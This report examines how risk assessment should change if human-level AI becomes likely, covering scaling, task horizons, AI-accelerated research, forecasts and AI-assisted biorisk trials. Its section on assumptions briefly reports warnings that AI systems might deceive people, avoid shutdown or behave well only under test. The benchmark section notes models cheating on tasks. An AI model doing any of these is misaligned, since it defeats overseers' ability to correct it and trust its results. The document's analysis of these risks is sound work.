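# How risk assessment across society should change if human-level or superhuman AI becomes a serious prospect

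## What risk assessment assumes, and what advanced AI could change

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, to decide what to do about it. Governments use it to decide where to build flood walls and how much vaccine to stockpile. Insurers price policies with it, and armies use it to choose which wars to prepare for. Most of the estimates come from experience of a world in which a limited number of skilled people, working at human speed, design weapons, break into computer networks, develop medicines and run power stations.

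That background has become less secure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI developer Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Experts disagree about whether and when those organisations will succeed. Assessors cannot wait for them to agree, because leaving AI out of an estimate that covers the next five or thirty years amounts to assuming that AI will make no difference.

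### How a risk assessment works

A town beside a river illustrates the basic terms. The river is the hazard, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines in the standard way as a potential source of harm. A flood is the event, and ruined houses are the consequence. Likelihood is the chance of the event within a stated number of years, called the assessment period. Severity is the size of the consequence. Exposure means the people and property in the water's path, and vulnerability means how easily the water harms them. Safeguards, such as levees and evacuation plans, make floods less likely or reduce the damage. The United Nations definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk assessment* (2017), covers hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to cope. Where people do harm on purpose, analysts often replace the hazard with a threat,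 which covers who might act, with what intentions and what abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, takes this approach.

Multiplying the terms gives the expected loss. Suppose the town has $2 billion of buildings on the flood plain, a flood comes once in 50 years on average, and each flood destroys a tenth of their value. The expected loss is $2 billion × 1/50 × 1/10, or $4 million a year. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the same terms in its National Risk Index, which covers 18 natural hazards in every American county, and then adjusts for social vulnerability and community resilience. *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the index's frequencies and ratios of loss to value come mostly from historical data.

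Governments score scenarios for harms that are too rare or too varied for such calculations. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of 95 serious risks, assesses each risk by its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Each scenario gets a severity from 1 to 5 and a likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

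These assessments also rely heavily on historical records. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, hazard experts set likelihoods from historical data and refine them in discussion. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) draws on historical precedents, expert judgement, modelling and the state of safeguards such as vaccines. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) has no entry for "Disease X", the name for a dangerous pathogen that nobody has encountered yet. The agency expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but did not think its method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. The National Risk Register, whose method is very similar, does rate a pandemic of that kind, at 5–25% over five years. Two parts of the UK government therefore differ on how to treat a hazard with no historical record, and advanced AI is also such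 a hazard.

Many decisions depend on the results. Hospitals and local health teams use UKHSA's scores to plan for outbreaks, and Maryland's emergency managers used FEMA's index to find communities with high coastal flood risk and few means of transport. Insurers use expected losses to set premiums and reserves. Bank supervisors use loss estimates to judge how much capital a bank must hold against a bad year. Military planners, by contrast, prepare a response to a contingency before they agree on its probability, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that everyone else do the same. (Language models drafted most of that report for the US research organisation RAND, whose staff directed and checked them.) AI developers have recently begun to assess risks too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models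 for specific dangerous abilities, and a model that reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance, must have stricter safeguards.

### Human-level AI, superhuman AI and scaling

Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. Superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best people, either in one field or across nearly all of them. AI has been superhuman in single fields for years, as with AlphaGo in the board game Go and AlphaFold in predicting protein shapes. Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power and data, during both training and use.

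Other writers set different thresholds, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is lower than the level of skilled work. Their threshold for "superintelligence" is much higher than superhuman performance in one field. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. Some are based on occupations or economic value and others on the pursuit of goals without human direction, while "transformative AI" is defined by effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

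*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no clear reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. Definitions also depend on what people want to use them for. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that both sides of the ensuing dispute largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The choice of definition also makes a large difference to forecasts. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

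A system's specific abilities matter more for estimating a particular risk than whether it is labelled AGI. A system may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at running a long project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable in Washington whose participants wanted officials to watch for abilities such as automated research and long unsupervised operation, and to put less weight on academic test scores. Dangerous abilities may also arrive before any system meets a definition of AGI, so a health agency or a bank supervisor has no reason to wait for an announcement that AGI has been achieved.

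### Five assumptions that such systems would weaken

Anyone who estimates a rate from records assumes that *past frequencies guide the future*. That assumption was already becoming less reliable. GAO cites official counts of 14 American disasters that cost over $1 billion each in 2018 and 27 in 2024. Statisticians can measure a trend like that as it develops, but a new AI capability may give them no trend to measure. Ten years of records of fraud by people are little help in estimating fraud by a million copies of a program that writes and speaks like a bank's own staff.

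A second reason the worst deliberate attacks get low likelihood scores is that *dangerous skills are scarce*. Few people both want to kill thousands and have the training to do it. If an AI system could coach a lone extremist through laboratory work that now takes a trained team, the number of possible attackers would grow even if no one's intentions changed. The cost of computing also affects how many people could get such help. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if current trends in hardware and algorithms hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on practice, which AI advice does not supply. Experiments are therefore needed to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with the other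 means available.

Assessors also tend to assume that *failures are largely independent*. If two checks each miss one error in a hundred, and they fail for unrelated reasons, together they will miss one in ten thousand. If both run on the same AI model, together they may still miss close to one in a hundred. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory and any flaws. A thousand hospitals that check prescriptions with one model could all approve the same wrong dose on the same morning. Insurers call these correlated losses. UKHSA assesses its risks in isolation, except for winter illnesses that strike together.

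Evacuations, product recalls and ceasefire talks all depend on *harm unfolding slowly enough for people to respond*. A company's staff have three weeks to notice an intruder who takes that long to work through its network, but far less time to notice an AI agent that needs only twenty minutes. Assessments can also fall behind. Sarma and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of the year because AI capabilities advanced faster than its annual cycle.

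Finally, most engineering assumes that *the hazard does not act against the safeguards*. A river, for example, does not search a levee for its weak point. Police and armies have always faced opponents who do, but it would be new for a technical product, of the kind engineers test and certify, to do so. Several speakers at the Washington roundtable warned that systems built to achieve goals in competitive settings might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped them keep operating. A model that could distinguish a safety test from real use might behave well only in the test, in which case an inspector could learn very little from a pass.

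One of these assumptions could fail years before the others. A popular AI product can create shared flaws even if it is not very intelligent, but a system has to be fairly capable to work around its own safeguards.

### One formula for an uncertain prospect

Suppose an assessor accepts all this and still does not know whether the AI in question will exist. Probability theory handles the case with a weighted average:

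total risk = *p* × (risk if the AI exists) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it does not)

Here *p* is the probability that AI with a stated ability exists in the year concerned. The conditional estimate is the risk if it exists, and the baseline estimate is the risk if it does not. Suppose a harm has a probability of 0.1% a year without advanced AI and 5% a year with it, and *p* is 10%. The case with advanced AI contributes 0.5 percentage points and the case without it contributes 0.09, so the overall risk is 0.59% a year. That is almost six times the baseline, and about 85% of it comes from a case the assessor considers unlikely.

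In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied the same formula to the chance that a scientific argument is wrong. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Extra uncertainty could also lower an estimate, but they point out that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. The formula matters less when the baseline is higher. With a baseline of 4% instead of 0.1%, the invented example gives 4.1%, a difference too small to change anyone's plans.

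Nobody has observed either *p* or the risk if the AI exists. The table varies both and keeps the baseline at 0.1% a year.

| Yearly risk if the AI exists | Total if *p* = 1% | Total if *p* = 10% | Total if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (AI halves the risk) | 0.0995% | 0.095% | 0.075% |
| 0.5% | 0.104% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.149% | 0.59% | 2.55% |
| 20% | 0.299% | 2.09% | 10.05% |

The totals range from slightly below the baseline to a hundred times the baseline. Both unknowns also depend on how the AI is defined. A more demanding definition lowers *p* and usually raises the conditional estimate, so combining *p* from a forecast about modest systems with a conditional estimate from a paper about much stronger ones gives a total that is too high.

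People who disagree about AI risk often have different terms of the sum in mind. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. Those who think AI is mostly hype would put *p* near zero for anything dramatic. Those who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, which institutions adopt over decades, can accept that capable systems will exist. They can still keep the conditional estimate near the baseline, because defences have time to spread. Those who expect superintelligence raise both *p* and the conditional estimate.

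*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle was lost, argues that a total made of guesses is better than none. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. The standard worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which counting tiny probabilities lets a sufficiently lurid claim block almost anything. The essay replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but an argument based on those claims is only as strong as the judgement of the people who make them. An assessor can avoid this problem with a more modest use of the formula, which is to try several values, see which of them would change a decision, and spend the research money on those.

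### Risks that AI could lower

The first row of the table is a serious possibility. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have already searched for new uses of existing drugs, found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches to repair them. The Federation of American Scientists adds better forecasting and stronger defences for computer networks, public health and infrastructure. If an epidemic has a 4% chance in any year and AI-designed vaccines would cut that to 1%, a *p* of 10% lowers the overall annual chance to 3.7%. Such gains can't exceed the baseline risk. The chance of a catastrophe that starts at 0.1% a year can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but can rise by much more, while common infections and everyday crime leave far more room for improvement.

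The same AI ability can often both raise and lower a risk. Drug discovery is the roundtable's usual example, since methods that find medicines can also help someone find poisons. With software flaws, much depends on whether defenders or attackers act first. Defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been patched. The conditional estimate must therefore be a net figure, and it may well change sign over time, with more danger in the months before defenders catch up and less afterwards. A single likelihood score for a five-year period would hide this change by averaging the increase and the decrease.

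## How plausible human-level AI from scaling is

To use the weighted average, an assessor needs a value for *p*, the probability that the AI in question exists. There is no past frequency of human-level AI from which to estimate *p*. The evidence consists of trends in what AI systems can do, measurements of how far AI already speeds up its own development, many forecasts and, more indirectly, the prices of government bonds. Most of the measurements and many of the forecasts moved towards earlier dates during 2026. Some of the most important evidence comes from inside AI companies, and outsiders can check very little of it.

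### From predicting text to practising tasks

Language models learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the error in those predictions falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For computing power the curve is

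error = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*

where *C* is the computing power spent on training, and *C*₀ and *α* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kaplan's team found an *α* of about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of words or word fragments in the data (*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, 2024), so a larger model has to be trained on less data. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

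Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not how low that error must be before the model can write a legal brief or plan an experiment. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the same pattern in images and text over many orders of magnitude. Researchers are still trying to explain the pattern, so they can't use theory to predict where it will stop.

Since about 2024, developers have scaled more than text prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power each time someone uses the model. Written reasoning makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 sets of test questions that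 models answered without it. GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, got half right when the questions took people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models get half right, measured by the time people take, has doubled only about once a year since 2019. With written reasoning and tools, similar models complete software tasks that take people many hours.

The research organisation Epoch AI credits reasoning models with a general speed-up in AI progress. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

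### Task horizons

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

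In a January revision, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from roughly 14.5 hours to about 12.

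METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest models fail at few of the tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. Some models also cheat. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

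METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

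Even on software, an AI with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace a professional for a week. METR's timings resemble those of a new contractor who does not know the project, and most of its tasks have come with clear instructions and automatic marking. No one knows which horizon would amount to human-level AI, either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a similar uncertainty about automated coding as a reason to look for other measures.

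One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number and so depends less on any one test. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. People can use this relationship to estimate horizons for models METR has not tested, but the index is built from test scores, so it shares their bias towards work that a program can mark.

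### AI research inside the companies

Records of real work show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

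Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from the index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. By October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. And if real work improved as fast as test results, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, the time five doublings take at the recent pace. Naam's data are a strong reason to distrust exact dates read off METR's chart, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI to be decades away.

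Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can check their work with little effort. The most detailed attempt to measure the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed researchers and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

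Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam, however, cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

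Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also pointed out that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

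Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Better models come from more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff guess about twelve times in informal polls.

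That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence. One problem with such answers, which METR (2026) explained in a survey on AI use earlier in the year, is that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before.

Whether such gains can sustain themselves depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 5%, which then brings 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to 20%. If every round brought more than the one before, progress would keep accelerating without any increase in outside effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate which case applies by multiplying the strengths of all the links in the loop. Their rough calculation in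 September was that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. METR's later estimate is compatible with this, because a loop whose gains fade can still speed up progress for a while. They also allow that AI might get better at AI research tests without getting better at most other valuable work.

Under Anthropic's safety rules, a model capability threshold is crossed when the pace of progress has doubled and AI plausibly caused the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found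 it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### What could slow progress

Scaling laws imply that each further improvement of the same size takes more compute and data than the last. The supply of good text is limited, and models learn less from it each time it is repeated. Chips come from a few factories, and data centres need power stations and grid connections that take years to build. Some of the recent rapid progress may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training budgets, so developers could increase it very quickly, but they can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share.

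Cost may delay the use of AI even where it is capable of the work. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median researcher's use would cost $600,000, more than most skilled workers earn in a year. If the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues project, the same use would cost $150 a day in two years. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

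Other sceptics doubt the approach itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that systems trained to predict text lack an adequate model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do not reason reliably. Even people who expect human-level AI soon accept part of this. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the abilities AI still lacks, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

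Marcus has been wrong about at least one specific forecast. He dismissed a July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and the progress came within about a year. But mathematics is a field where answers can be checked. The judgement tests in METR's November update are closer to what sceptics have in mind, and models did poorly on them.

### Forecasts and their record

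The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

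In August the most bullish member of the group gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason the forecast has since changed, so an assessor who treats the report and the new forecast as independent evidence would count much of the same evidence twice. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

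Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes a test in which a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 must work out general relativity (The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026)). He has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take the technology seriously.

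A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives much later dates, with a median of 2050 if AGI arrives this century (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this definition with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction properly.

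| Forecast | What must exist | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Better than the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
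| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. The AI Impacts survey uses the most demanding definition in the table, which includes physical tasks, yet its median date is slightly earlier than the panel's. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

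People who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Most forecasters on the panel expected the 80% task horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or national income by now.

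The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann Hypothesis in a computer language that lets a program check every step. If either proof is correct, the median forecast was almost three decades too late.

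An assessor should correct only partly for this record. Todd's examples come from one short period in which progress sped up, so a single mistake about the trend could have caused many of the misses. They are also largely tests with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics may be less wrong about management or diplomacy. Earlier forecasters also sometimes overestimated progress. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

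### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be better than those of people who merely answer surveys. In a 2023 essay Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation, to find out whether markets expect transformative AI. The standard model gives roughly

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + *θ* × expected growth

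where *θ* measures how much less people value an extra dollar as they get richer. With *θ* at 1, impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 20%, they would have little reason to save for a richer future, and the rate would rise to 21%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would also raise it, by five points, because savings are worthless to the dead. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) the same economists developed the argument formally.

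They observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either markets did not expect transformative AI for decades or markets were badly wrong. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason why expecting transformative AI would raise rates. If control over AI labour will go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives, households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises rates substantially in the model.

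The test has several weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods, such as a cure for dementia, a dollar saved today may buy something far more valuable later, which gives people a reason to save more. People who fear a catastrophe may also keep saving in case it doesn't happen. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, that means investors became less confident of rapid growth or less worried about extreme outcomes, but the model could also be wrong about how investors react to AI. And if superforecasters can underestimate AI companies' revenue, bond traders presumably can too. Low rates are therefore some evidence against human-level AI arriving early, but not enough to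 outweigh direct measurements of what AI can do.

### A defensible range for 2030 and 2040

An assessor could defend any probability from about 10% to 60% that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2030. For 2040, the range is about 30% to 90%. Both ranges are based on judgement rather than a formula.

The lower limits start from a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its members gave an 80% chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and half of that probability falls before 2050. Spreading the resulting 40% evenly over the years to 2050 gives about 7% by 2030 and 23% by 2040. Panels of this kind have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, so the lower limits should be somewhat higher. A straight line through the AI Impacts answers gives 16% by 2030 and 36% by 2040.

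The upper figures give weight to the AI Futures Project's forecast without adopting its assumptions. That forecast would put most of the probability before 2030, but it assumes that nobody slows development, and in September the heads of several leading AI companies backed a call to slow it. It also relies on METR's largely redacted evidence, and on progress in work that can be checked carrying over to work that requires judgement. Even so, a figure as high as 90% is reasonable for 2040, because that date leaves well over a decade for delays and failed attempts.

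The width of the range affects the estimated risk. In the earlier example, where a harm has a yearly probability of 0.1% without advanced AI and 5% with it, the total is 0.59% if *p* is 10% and 3.04% if *p* is 60%. Assessors need not wait for better forecasts to recommend a precaution that is justified at both values. If a risk depends on a narrower ability, they should estimate *p* for that ability. AI already has some of these abilities, such as finding flaws in software, so *p* is 1 for them.

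## Epidemics caused by people: a forecast tied to an AI test

Forecasters gave a conditional estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic shortly before the condition came true. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (efforts to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks) and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025; "LLM" stands for large language model) reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

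The participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. One level was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. On that assumption, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the earlier estimate. Superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Safety experts have long considered a lack of troubleshooting skill, which the test covers, a serious obstacle for terrorists, because someone who can follow written instructions may still not know what to do when an experiment fails.

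### A result that came years early

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio published results in which the best AI systems beat virologists with doctorates. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties, as Luca Righetti, one of the survey's authors, notes in a post for METR (2026). Because the survey had asked about a team, which can pool its knowledge, the researchers also compared o3 with teams of virologists and found that it already performed as well as the best ones.

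TIME reported the study in July 2025 under a headline saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. If that is right, the yearly probability has risen by 1.2 percentage points. That adds more than 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000), because 100,000 is the smallest death toll that the question counts. The deaths would all come in the few years with such an epidemic, when the toll would be far above this average.

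### Whether the experts must accept 1.5%

Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% if AI passes a test, and then learns only that AI has passed, must either accept 1.5% or admit that the earlier answer was a mistake. An expert might try to avoid this by arguing that AI passed so early because the test is easier for a machine than virologists supposed, which would make the pass a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

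The survey's wording largely undercuts that argument. The experts estimated the risk in 2028 assuming that AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026, years before most of them expected it. Their estimates should therefore already account for the possibility that an early pass meant the test was weak. AI actually achieved the result about a year before the survey's assumed date, which is a much smaller surprise than the gap between 2025 and the 2030s.

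A better excuse is that the experts had little reason to think hard about the risk after an early pass, because they must have thought an early pass unlikely. People often give careless answers about situations they don't expect to face. If the risk is 0.3% overall and 1.5% after an early pass, the weighted average from the first section means the chance of an early pass can't be more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. An expert who gave it a 5% chance would have put the risk without it at about 0.24%. (Group medians need not fit the formula exactly, but each person's answers should.) An expert who offers this excuse, though, is withdrawing the original estimate and should explain what was wrong with it.

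Experts can also change their minds because they learn something other than the test result. A model that passes a troubleshooting test makes an epidemic more likely only if it helps people do laboratory work they could not do before. When the experts answered, nobody had good evidence about whether it would. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had just reviewed the research and found it immature, often speculative and limited in its methods.

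### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the tasks, and the assessors did not know which group each result came from. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus, with a harmless virus as the final product.

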